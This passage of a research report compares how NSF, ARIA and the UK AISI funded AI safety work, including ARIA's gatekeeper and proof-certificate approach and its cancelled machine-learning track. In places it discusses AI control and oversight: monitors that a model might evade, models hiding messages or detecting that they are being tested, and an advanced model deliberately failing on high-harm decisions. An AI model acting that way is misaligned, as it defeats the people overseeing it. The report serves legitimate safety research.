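Counting university departments makes the program look broader. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, describes a control project led by Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical science and engineering, with one colleague from computer science and another from electrical engineering. The Georgia Tech investigator, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, is a professor of aerospace engineering. According to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, his team uses control theory, formal methods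 and the study of groups of autonomous machines. Several engineering departments teach control theory, so a program can draw on all of them and still fund much the same mathematics.

None of the 14 summaries or titles presents interpretability as the main method, although NSF had asked for it. Interpretability researchers may not have applied, or may have applied and been rejected. Outsiders can't tell which, because NSF keeps its reviews confidential and names only the funded projects.

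### A robot that learns from slipping

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of Penn, with partners at Berkeley, want a four-legged robot to carry out search and rescue over unpredictable ground and in bad weather. Mallon describes the project as having two phases joined in a loop.

In the design phase, the team prepares the robot for "known unknowns", problems that engineers can foresee. They randomly vary the training environments, or search for the worst conditions they expect and train the robot to cope with them. They also want to know how much data the robot needs, and which data, because one slip on a patch of oil teaches it much more about safety than hours of walking on a flat floor. Matni says there is no precise theory yet for measuring this difference, and the team plans to develop one and test it on robots.

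In the deployment phase, the robot will meet problems nobody foresaw. It must first recognise that it is outside its training, then balance caution against exploration, because it can't learn to cross strange surfaces if it backs away from all of them. What it learns is used in the next design. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said, as long as the robot succeeds in the end.

The project's aims and equipment come from control engineering, but the question of how much data safety requires belongs to learning theory. Its weakness as a model for advanced AI is that it depends on failures minor enough to repeat. A rescue team can accept losing a robot in a ditch, but an advanced AI system's first serious failure might cause lasting harm.

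### Making networks small enough to verify

Hoang-Dung Tran of Nebraska and Weiming Xiang of Augusta University took a more formal approach. NSF's abstract describes a new specification language, probabilistic star temporal logic. Engineers use temporal logics to state what must hold over time. Adding probabilities would let them specify, for example, that a car must stay on the track for the next ten seconds with a probability of at least 99%. The team's tools would then show whether the car meets that requirement and measure how safe it is. The team planned to test the tools on small self-driving cars.

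Large neural networks are hard to verify, so the team also looks for ways to make them smaller. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) describes replacing one network of 200 artificial neurons with several networks of 20 that each cover part of the system's range, along with rules for switching between them.

Another way is to compress a network, for example by deleting connections, and then prove that compression has changed little. Xiang measures the change by the maximal discrepancy

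ρ = max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖, taken over all x in X.

Here f₁ is the original network, f₂ is the compressed one, and X is the set of permitted inputs. If ρ is 0.1, the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1. If the original stays within a limit by at least 0.1, the compressed network stays within it too. The team uses verification methods that compute bounds for a whole set of inputs at once. Testing can't establish ρ, because X may contain infinitely many inputs and the largest difference could occur at one that nobody tried.

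This is useful for a network that steers a small car, but the method would have to become far more efficient before anyone could apply it to a language model with billions of parameters. The same difficulty limited the defence programmes.

### Measuring when a language model is unreliable

The Illinois award is the clearest example of machine learning in the program. It gave Han Zhao and Tong Zhang $800,000, the maximum for a Foundation project, to measure and improve the safety of large language models (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*).

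Developers often judge a model's answers by asking people to label them, but labelling takes time and people disagree. Zhao and Zhang want measures that a computer can calculate from the answers alone. They base these on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that defines the distance between two distributions as the least effort needed to turn one into the other, like reshaping a heap of sand. If a patient asks about a medicine in two equivalent ways and the model's likely answers are far apart, at least one set of answers is suspect. The researchers can also compare an answer with documents from the internet to estimate whether it is true.

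They divide safety into three parts: a model should respond appropriately to unusual situations, give logically consistent answers in similar contexts, and serve its user's objectives without making false or misleading statements. They call the last part "Alignment Safety", but it covers only part of alignment as this report defines it, because a model could answer honestly and still resist human oversight.

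Once the team has used the measures to find unsafe behaviour, it can retrain an open model, whose parameters anyone can change, to make that behaviour less likely. For closed models, which only their owners can change, the team plans to improve the answers by prompting repeatedly.

Although this is empirical machine learning, it fits NSF's template well. Zhao and Zhang turned a vague worry about chatbots into quantities that a program can compute, which gave them a safety property to test. Their project suggests that the four sections did not rule out language-model research, but that its researchers had to invent definitions that control engineers already had. However, a model can be consistent and wrong, so a good consistency score is weak evidence of safety.

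### Open Philanthropy's $5 million

The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, equal to a quarter of the planned budget. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI and said NSF would use the money to fund foundational research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems.

NSF limited the risk that a private funder with strong views would bias the public competition. As observers of the review, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could read the proposals, the panels' summaries and the reviews with names removed, but had no say in the awards. Their employees could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, or write a letter supporting one. Both organizations receive information from the winners' annual and final reports.

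These safeguards applied to choosing winners, but a funder has more influence over disciplines when it helps to write the call for proposals. NSF published this call under all three organisations' names, as a program built on their joint goals, so Open Philanthropy must at least have accepted the scope. It may also have asked for the passages on unintended objectives and on inspecting a model's internal logic, which match its interest in advanced AI, but NSF has not published drafts or correspondence that would show who wrote what.

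The emphasis on formal guarantees plausibly originated inside government. NSF held a workshop on safety and trust in AI in September 2022, five months before the call, with particular attention to formal methods, verification and theory. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022) lists Pavithra Prabhakar of NSF, later one of the program's four contact officers, as the speaker who set out the workshop's goals. Kathleen Fisher, who had started DARPA's HACMS program, gave a keynote on whether people can trust AI. Her talk shows direct contact between the defence work and NSF, but it doesn't prove that she influenced the call. The other keynote speaker, Deborah Raji, spoke about auditing algorithms and holding their makers accountable, a subject much less evident in the awards.

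Little in the list of winners suggests that Open Philanthropy steered the selection. Only two of the 11 first-round projects clearly concern generative systems, and a funder worried about advanced AI would presumably have preferred more work on large general-purpose models. Open Philanthropy may have had its largest effect on the program's size, or on whether NSF ran it at all, but neither can be inferred from the published documents.

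### What happened to the money and the program

NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round, more than the $10 million it had planned. That left $9.1 million of the original $20 million for the second round. The only known second-round amount is $800,000 for Illinois, which brings documented awards to $11.7 million. NSF's plans were all subject to available funds. It is unclear whether NSF awarded the rest, because the list of awards is incomplete and there is no public total for the second round.

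The program closed on schedule. NSF had announced only two deadlines, the last on 16 January 2024, and the federal grants listing gives an archive date of 15 February 2024. Archiving a call a month after its last deadline is routine, and it happened before the US administration changed in 2025, so the "archived" label on the program's page is not evidence that the program was cancelled for political reasons. The research continued after the program closed, with the Purdue and Georgia Tech awards and the Arizona State part of the first-round project on reinforcement learning running until September 2027.

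Some people involved in the program wanted to broaden it. The investigators' meeting in February 2025 was also the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI*, and the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists "to broaden the scope of SLES" among the workshop's purposes. The organisers invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing because they considered both fields critical to safety and wanted perspectives beyond those of the existing investigators. One of the four working groups discussed attacks on AI systems and defences against them, the subject NSF had ruled out in 2023.

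*Science of Safe AI* recommends bringing together four communities: researchers who study how people interact with AI, machine-learning theorists, builders of large models, and formal-methods researchers. Those who study how people interact with AI would help decide which guarantees people need, because engineers can't settle this alone when safety depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The argument for public funding is that companies give safety a low priority because they find it hard to profit from. But the workshop's participants included many researchers who would be eligible for this funding, so their support for it is unsurprising.

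No successor to SLES appears in NSF's public listings or on its archived page. Related research continues through other grants. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a five-year award to the University of Florida, which began in June 2025 under NSF's standing scheme for early-career academics. The researchers will find the assumptions a learning-enabled machine depends on, check them, and help the machine recover when they fail. Another NSF award, *Controlling Generative Models*, provides $594,753 for making the output of text and image generators more predictable.

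NSF also funded interpretability research outside the program. It gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which US researchers can observe the internal computations of large language models. That grant is nearly as large as the first round of SLES, so the program's preference for control engineering does not necessarily reflect that of NSF as a whole.

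## Why did ARIA bet on mathematics and drop its machine-learning track?

ARIA wanted a single method that would work for power grids, clinical trials and supply chains, whereas NSF funded separate teams that each chose their own system and defined safety for it. In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme in which mathematicians would define the method, machine-learning researchers would build it, and other teams would try it out in industry. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, before making the main award, because it expected AI companies to develop the same abilities anyway.

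### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and was its first director. He told The Next Web (2024) that the big AI companies' approaches to safety rely on finite samples and offer no guarantees. For example, a developer who tests a model on a million questions learns little about a failure that happens once in a hundred million.

Dalrymple's alternative belongs to a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which he and his co-authors described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). These methods combine a specification of acceptable outcomes, a world model that predicts mathematically what will happen when an AI system acts, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In ARIA's version, the verifier checks a proof certificate, which is evidence a simple program can confirm without repeating the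 search that found it.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls the combination a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for one application. If a grid operator wanted an AI system to balance supply and demand, the work might go like this:

1. Engineers, with help from an AI system, write a world model of the grid, including how power flows through the lines and how demand varies.
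2. They specify that the chance of overloading any line in the next day must stay below one in a thousand.
3. An AI system trains a controller and searches for a certificate that the controller meets this limit.
4. A small checking program accepts or rejects the certificate, and the operator switches the controller on only if the program accepts it.
5. A monitor then compares the grid's behaviour with the world model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two disagree.

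The operator doesn't have to trust the AI system that found the certificate, because the checker would reject an invalid certificate. This is attractive if the AI system might be deceptive. But the operator still has to trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

ARIA also had a political aim. It hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In an early document, ARIA proposed joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing with other countries, and hoped that the UK would pioneer such collaboration.

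### A certificate worked through

Suppose a robot starts three metres from a cliff edge and drives inland. According to the world model, each step takes it one metre further from the edge with probability 10/11. With probability 1/11 it slips and ends up one metre nearer. How likely is it ever to reach the edge?

Simulating the robot's future can't settle this, because the robot may keep driving forever. Someone can instead propose a quantity V that measures danger. Let d be the distance to the edge in metres, and let

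V = 10⁻ᵈ.

V is never negative, and it equals 1 at the edge, the only unsafe position. At the start it is 10⁻³, or 0.001. A slip multiplies V by 10 and a good step divides it by 10, so the average value after one step is

(1/11) × 10V + (10/11) × V/10 = V.

V therefore never rises on average. Now imagine many runs, each of which ends when the robot reaches the edge or has taken n steps. The average of V at the end of these runs can be at most 0.001, its starting value. V is 1 in every run that reached the edge and at least 0 in all the others, so the average is at least as large as the fraction of runs that reached the edge. It follows that

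chance of reaching the edge ≤ average final V ≤ starting V = 0.001.

This holds for every n, so the chance of ever reaching the edge is at most 0.1%. Mathematicians call a quantity like V a supermartingale and the bound Ville's inequality. The same argument works for any system in which V is never negative, never rises on average and is at least 1 in every unsafe state.

The checker needs to confirm only those three conditions, regardless of who found V or how. For a grid, V would depend on thousands of changing quantities, and nobody could write it down by hand. In its May 2026 thesis, which sets out the programme's argument, ARIA proposes training a neural network to serve as V and checking the result. The checker would have to cover every possible state of the grid, including those that never came up in training.

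The proof guarantees the bound only if the world model is accurate. If the ground is wet and the robot slips one time in five, its true chance of reaching the edge is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, which is roughly 16 times the guaranteed figure even though the proof contains no mistake. The model also assumes that the edge won't crumble and that the chance of a slip stays the same after several slips in a row, which might not be true on a patch of ice.

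Engineers can get a guarantee without knowing the exact slip rate. If they know only that the robot slips at most one time in five, they can use V = 4⁻ᵈ, which never rises on average at any slip rate up to that limit, though the guarantee weakens to 1.6%. ARIA wanted its modelling language to express both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty about those probabilities.

### Why the plan needed mathematicians

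The robot's world model has one changing number and one source of chance. A model of a power grid has to include currents that vary continuously, switches that are on or off, unpredictable demand and perhaps a neural network controller. Engineers describe these in separate mathematical languages, such as differential equations for the currents and Markov processes for the demand. A proof about the whole grid has to combine them. ARIA therefore asked theorists for a common language that allows infinitely many states, including states that no finite list of numbers can describe.

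ARIA bet on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. An electronic circuit, a computer program and a model of goods moving through a factory can all be drawn as diagrams of parts joined according to rules. Category theorists work out what such diagrams have in common. They can also help establish when guarantees about the parts carry over to the whole system, so that engineers who have proved facts about a battery and a transmission line don't have to start again when they connect the two.

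Logicians were to supply the specifications. ARIA suggests that a specification could, for example, limit the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. Control theorists already had certificates like V, such as the Lyapunov functions they have long used to prove that a machine settles after a disturbance.

ARIA compares its most ambitious goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most business databases. Codd's theory outlasted the machines of its day, and ARIA hopes AI agents will use its new language in a similar way.

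ARIA originally planned to use machine learning to help experts build models of complicated real-world systems and to train controllers that could be verified. This work depended on the mathematicians, who first had to develop the language that the AI systems would be trained to write in.

### What ARIA funded

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 as active and seven as closed. It doesn't say whether the closed projects finished as planned or ended early. It also lists six projects on sociotechnical integration, covering law, economics and public deliberation. ARIA (2025) planned to give three to six teams a total of £14.2 million for software infrastructure and human-computer interfaces. Nine teams won grants for the first phase of applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

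The table sorts the theory and sociotechnical projects into this report's six groups based on their titles. TA1 to TA3 are ARIA's labels for its technical areas, the separately funded parts of a programme.

| Technical area | Projects | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory (TA1.1) | 22 | Theoretical computer science and mathematics 13; formal methods and control 8; learning theory 1 |
| Infrastructure and interfaces (TA1.2, TA1.3) | 3 to 6 planned | Not sorted |
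| Sociotechnical integration (TA1.4) | 6 | Cognitive science, social science and law 4; economics 1; theoretical computer science and mathematics 1 |
| Machine learning (original TA2) | Up to 5 planning grants; main award cancelled | Empirical machine learning |
| Applications, first phase (original TA3) | 9 | Not sorted |
| Cybersecurity (new TA2) | 3 to 6 building teams and 1 attacking team planned | Mainly formal methods |

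Of the 28 sorted projects, 14 fall under theoretical computer science and mathematics, and none under empirical machine learning. Some projects could be counted as either mathematics or formal methods, however. Two projects counted as mathematics, led by Matteo Capucci and Pawel Sobocinski, develop languages for writing specifications. Counting them as formal methods instead would leave 11 projects in mathematics and 10 in formal methods.

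NSF's winners were mostly engineers with a robot or vehicle to test, while many of ARIA's theorists have none. ARIA's project titles include "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" and "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets". Vanessa Kosoy's closed project on learning-theoretic AI safety is the only one that clearly belongs to learning theory. ARIA also funded applicants that NSF's rules would have excluded, including two independent researchers, a company called Hashberg, and teams at universities in Pisa and Tallinn.

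The application teams needed a different kind of knowledge, about how specific industries work. According to ARIA, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before deciding which of their problems suited the programme's methods.

### How ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation. It wanted that organisation to set an example in governance and security, because the abilities it developed might be globally significant and could do damage if used carelessly. In the first phase of selection, ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams, each with one or two full-time people, three and a half months to write a full proposal. In the second, anyone could apply for the £18 million by 1 October 2025.

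By then ARIA had relaxed the standard of proof for this work. In a revision of the first thesis, it said it would also consider AI systems that estimate probabilities without a guaranteed limit on the error, if their training included deliberate attempts to make them fail. These estimates needed only an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that they would approach the right answer as computation grows without limit. This guarantee is much weaker than the robot's certificate, because an operator can't use it to determine how wrong today's estimate could be.

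In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple described how the selection ended. As the deadline approached, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not choose no winner. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised he could, but he agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

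Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations for four or five models in a row. He now thought many of the abilities that the £18 million would have funded were likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

Under its own rules, ARIA is supposed to fund work that probably wouldn't happen otherwise, so it had a strong reason to stop funding machine-learning abilities that companies were about to develop anyway. A common mathematical language for world models still qualified, since companies had no obvious commercial reason to create one. A loss of interest in machine learning is a weaker explanation, because ARIA's new plans rely on AI more heavily than the old ones did.

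The evidence since then partly supports Dalrymple's forecast. ARIA cites a benchmark in which AI models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove them correct. Standard models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language made for verification, but only 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. ARIA also cites a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch AI estimated that the job would take a person two to 17 weeks.

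People had already written the benchmark's specifications. The cancelled team would also have helped experts model grids and clinical trials, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to write down. The benchmark results therefore provide little evidence about whether companies' models can do that part of the job.

ARIA also gave up the ability to choose which organisation would do the machine-learning work and to set its security conditions. It now depends on models whose developers are not accountable to it. The May 2026 thesis lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

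### The new toolkit and the narrower applications

ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical toolkit. The toolkit had been meant for controllers of physical systems, but ARIA widened it to include software, computer chips and groups of AI agents whose work people need to audit.

Much of the planned software is a database for proofs. Ordinary proof tools suit a person editing text files, but ARIA wants many AI agents to work at once, each on its own copy, with the database merging their results. The database could reject any new entry without a valid proof, so every stored theorem would be correct as long as the checker and its axioms were sound. Other teams would design ways for people to inspect the specifications, which matter more once machines write the proofs.

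ARIA next changed the applications, dropping the planned second phase for physical systems such as energy networks in early 2026. The first nine projects could still run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could release powerful AI through gatekeepers, each limited to one job, instead of as general chatbots. This made sense only if companies kept their most dangerous models away from the public, and ARIA concluded that they wouldn't. A gatekeeper on a power company's own AI system doesn't stop an attacker who can get a powerful general model elsewhere.

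Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as technical adviser. In the May 2026 thesis she wrote, without giving evidence, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". She wrote that ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The main result so far is a £20 million funding call for cybersecurity, published on 20 May 2026. ARIA planned to pay three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important pieces of software and prove them secure, much as DARPA's HACMS program did for vehicles. One suggested target is a server for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. The team would have to prove that an attacker without permission can't get access, whatever bytes they send to the server.

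Projects run in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, then a separate red team attacks for one week and reports what it found. The blue team spends the last week reviewing the report and choosing its next target in discussion with ARIA. ARIA asked for experience in security, systems engineering, formal methods and the use of AI to write code and proofs. It expected each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on compute, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is about half of a typical grant. The programme began with theorists writing definitions. ARIA now expects teams to spend heavily on running AI models, which they use as tools rather than study.

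ARIA had planned to tell applicants its decision by the end of July. On its funding page for the autumn round, it names no winners but promises to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". The page also lists a further call for blue teams, which opened on 4 September 2026, with a cut-off of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November.

Only part of this work counts as alignment research in this report's sense. A verified SSH server protects people from attackers, including those who use AI, but it doesn't make an AI system follow anyone's intentions. Some of ARIA's other targets are closer to alignment. Verified barriers between programs could confine an untrusted AI agent, and tools for auditing the work of many agents would help people oversee them.

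### Could proof make AI safe?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. The robot example shows how a sound proof can give false assurance when one number is wrong, and an AI system that deals with people would need a model of how they respond. Proponents answer that engineers always rely on simplified models. On *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, the host described the goal as giving AI safety the explicit assumptions and tolerances that other engineering has. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge than unwritten ones. But bridge designers trust their models because generations of bridges have tested them, and no comparable record exists for models of how an AI system affects a society.

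ARIA's monitors are a better answer for physical systems. If the robot slips more often than its model predicts, a monitor can detect this and stop the robot. This works only when errors show up gradually, before the wrong model causes an accident.

Cybersecurity largely avoids the problem, because a computer's behaviour is much easier to model than a city's. ARIA argues that an attacker who can only send data over a network faces a bounded system that people could in principle describe completely. This argument doesn't cover attacks that rely on deceived employees, misconfigured machines, compromised suppliers or physical leaks such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that attacks without these elements account for 30–40% of the total cost. Even the computer itself can be hard to model, because makers often describe a processor's behaviour only in long, ambiguously worded documents. ARIA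 says it chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come quickly, but it is also the area where the programme's critics have the weakest case.

Harm remains hard to specify in every area. Proponents try to define only the harms possible in a given area, so a gatekeeper for a power grid needs to cover only the harms a grid can cause. Someone still has to decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and who should bear it, so the programme also funds social science. Dalrymple also argues that an AI system can exploit gaps in a set of tests more easily than it can cheat a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every case. He is right about the checker, but an AI system required to produce proofs may exploit gaps in the specification instead. ARIA's cybersecurity call warns that specifications may be incomplete and threat models may miss real attacks, so ARIA funds a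 red team.

Geoffrey Irving of AISI argued in 2024 that the bounds might be too weak to be useful. If someone had chosen V = 2⁻ᵈ for the robot, V would still never rise on average, so the certificate would be valid, but it would show only that the chance of reaching the edge is at most 12.5%. No operator would accept that risk, although the true figure under the same model is 0.1%. Bounds can be even weaker for large systems. If a grid has 1,000 parts and each has a separate 0.1% bound, adding them gives a bound of 100% for the whole grid, which is no better than having no bound.

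ARIA's main reply is that AI systems will search for better certificates than people can find. That would help if V were badly chosen, but not if the world model is vague. If the robot may slip as often as one time in five, no valid certificate can give a bound below 1.6%, however good the search is. The teams would need better measurements of the ground, which more mathematics can't supply. ARIA's decision to accept estimates without firm error limits suggests that it took this problem seriously well before it cancelled the machine-learning award.

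The cancelled second phase of applications would have been the programme's best test of whether bounds for physical systems can be tight enough for an operator to use. The cybersecurity teams will instead test whether AI can reduce the effort of producing proofs about software enough for ordinary use.

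## Which disciplines did the UK Alignment Project seek and fund?

AISI let applicants to its Alignment Project propose their own plans, whereas ARIA asked its mathematicians to contribute to a single plan for making AI safe. AISI published questions in eleven research areas, from cryptography to cognitive science, and funded 60 projects in the first round. According to AISI, these projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The six awards sorted below lean towards learning theory and experiments on models, but six are too few to show the overall mix of disciplines.

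### Who paid

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By 20 February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The coalition includes public bodies in the UK (including ARIA), Canada and Australia, companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

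The announcements gave amounts for only some of the contributions. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is nearly half of the new money and a fifth of the total. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. CIFAR funded four Canadian researchers, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where two of them are fellows. Private investors offered start-ups $100,000 to $2 million in venture capital, according to the online post *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*.

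This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. AISI launched its project with about $20 million, although some of that pays for two-year projects. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

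AI companies have an interest in which questions alignment researchers ask, so their money raises doubts about the research's independence. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that AISI could fund. This is plausible because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals. But AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company that stayed in the coalition could influence selection in a later round. Extra money can also change the mix of disciplines even if the donor doesn't choose any projects. For example, if several economists' proposals rank just below the cut-off, a larger budget could fund them.

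OpenAI's statement implies that AISI had more good proposals than it could afford. Of the 101 shortlisted proposals, 41 received nothing. The 60 funded projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. At that rate, OpenAI's grant would pay for about 12 projects, and funding the other 41 proposals would have cost roughly another £18 million. The real funding gap was probably smaller, because reviewers presumably rejected some of the 41 on quality.

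### The questions AISI asked

CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), the Canadian call, lists the eleven areas in the order below. AISI says its agenda runs roughly from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical. An asterisk marks a question that is typical of the field but not taken from AISI's agenda.

| Area | Example question | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information theory and cryptography | Can a model hide information in its outputs? | Theoretical computer science and mathematics |
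| Complexity theory | When can people or weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one? | Theoretical computer science and mathematics |
| Economic theory and game theory | How do limits on reasoning affect what an AI system does? | Economics and game theory |
| Probabilistic methods | How likely is a failure that is too rare to appear in tests?* | Learning theory and statistics |
| Learning theory | How does training determine what a model does in new settings? | Learning theory and statistics |
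| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | Can developers prove that a system trained by reward will stay safe?* | Learning theory and statistics |
| Cognitive science | How can developers learn from human judges who are biased or inattentive? | Cognitive science, social science and law |
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model when it produces an answer?* | Empirical machine learning |
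| Benchmark design and evaluation | How can researchers test a model that may try to deceive them? | Empirical machine learning |
| Post-training and elicitation | How can developers change a trained model's behaviour or find out what it can do?* | Empirical machine learning |
| AI monitoring and red-teaming | Can a monitor catch a model that is trying to evade it?* | Empirical machine learning |

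Four of the eleven areas are empirical machine learning, so the agenda was less theoretical than its opening headings suggest. None of the eleven is mainly formal methods or control engineering, although guarantees in reinforcement learning could count as control. Together, those two fields received most of NSF's awards and many of ARIA's. ARIA's Nora Ammann said at the launch that she hoped for joint work on mathematically rigorous assurance, which would complement Safeguarded AI.

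UK AISI was interested in impossibility results as well as working methods. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, it asks for proofs of what monitoring can and cannot detect. If someone proved that no monitor could find a certain kind of hidden message, developers would know not to rely on monitors to catch it. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares the hoped-for progress to the invention of entropy, the measure of uncertainty that made information theory far easier to work with. AISI suspects that AI security has similar intuitive ideas that nobody has yet expressed mathematically.

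The agenda covers many subjects, but much of its theory supports research on scalable oversight and debate. Scalable oversight means methods by which people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Debate is one such method, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. UK AISI acknowledged that many of the fund's alignment questions concern these topics, partly because its own teams had concentrated on them. In its own research agenda, AISI's alignment team said it planned to do theoretical work itself and to fund others to do it, in subjects including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory.

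Suppose a company uses a debate to find out whether a long program has a security flaw. The method depends on several disciplines:

- Complexity theorists can ask whether an honest debater has a winning strategy when the judge can't read the whole program.
- Learning theorists can ask whether training will produce a debater that uses this strategy.
- Economists can ask what happens when debaters can't consider every argument. Much existing alignment theory represents limited reasoning as limited computing power, and UK AISI asks whether other ways of representing it would predict different behaviour.
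- Cognitive scientists can test when human judges prefer a persuasive debater to a correct one.

A failure at any of these points could make the debate useless, which gave AISI a practical reason to recruit from all four fields.

The alignment team's agenda also describes a weakness in the guarantees the team hopes to get from learning theory. These would usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated error rate. If ε is 0.001, a system that makes a million decisions may get 1,000 of them wrong. Standard learning theory treats those failures as random, so most would fall on ordinary decisions. But a sufficiently advanced model might choose to fail on the 1,000 decisions where errors would do the most harm. The team therefore wanted to combine these guarantees with other evidence.

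UK AISI lists seven expert advisers. Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, both computer scientists, praise the project for seeking provable guarantees. Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter are machine learning researchers, Buck Shlegeris runs the AI control organisation Redwood Research, Marcelo Mattar is a psychologist and neuroscientist, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind. AISI lists no professor of economics or law among them. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post by an outside reader, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

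### From applications to grants

Researchers had six weeks to apply, until 10 September 2025. They submitted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's timetable, which it published before it knew how many applications it would receive, allowed one week to assess them.

AISI judged applications on whether they were relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver. The innovation criterion probably helped people from other fields, because AISI wanted more than incremental improvements and encouraged collaboration between disciplines. The requirement to be actionable was harder for pure theorists to meet, because they had to promise tangible outputs and explain how their findings would reach people who could use them.

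The team criterion required expertise and a track record. But the form asked for earlier work relevant to the proposed research, so a cryptographer could presumably list papers on cryptography without having published on alignment. Applicants also had to choose the research area that best fitted their project, so AISI knows how many bids each area attracted, but its announcement of the winners doesn't include those numbers.

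Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with one of AISI's Research Sponsors. They worked on the plan, the budget and the "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would lead to safer AI. This help would matter most to people new to alignment. For example, if an economist proposed fines for AI agents that break rules, a sponsor could point out that an agent has no money of its own and ask what would replace the fine during training. The economist might then redesign the project around the rewards that developers use to train models.

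After making the awards, AISI offered each project an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. This help came too late for most newcomers, because AISI had already rejected the great majority of applicants. It also gave AISI's chosen experts some influence over what the winners would study.

AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025. It announced the 60 winners on 20 February 2026, though some had heard earlier. The winning projects are in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

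### What the winners study

The table sorts six awards by their main method, into the same groups as NSF's and ARIA's.

| Lead researchers | Subject | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LawZero | An AI system that explains without acting on goals of its own | Empirical machine learning |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping (ELLIS Institute) | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Empirical machine learning |
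| Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford) | A more predictable training method | Learning theory and statistics |
| Van Roy (Stanford) | A mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous system | Learning theory and statistics |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari (Stanford) | The data that agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Learning theory and statistics |
| Bergemann and Morris (Yale and MIT) | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Economics and game theory |

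These six projects are not a representative sample. AISI picked three of them to show the range of its portfolio, and the other three come from two institutions that publicised their success. Stanford accounts for half of the table. None of the six is in complexity theory, cryptography or cognitive science, but this is weak evidence about the other 54 projects, and AISI reports that it did fund cognitive science.

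The sorting is also uncertain. The Silverstein and Ganguli project could count as empirical machine learning, which would make the totals three empirical projects and two in learning theory. Duchi's project could count partly as economics, since economists have long studied how to get people to report their preferences honestly.

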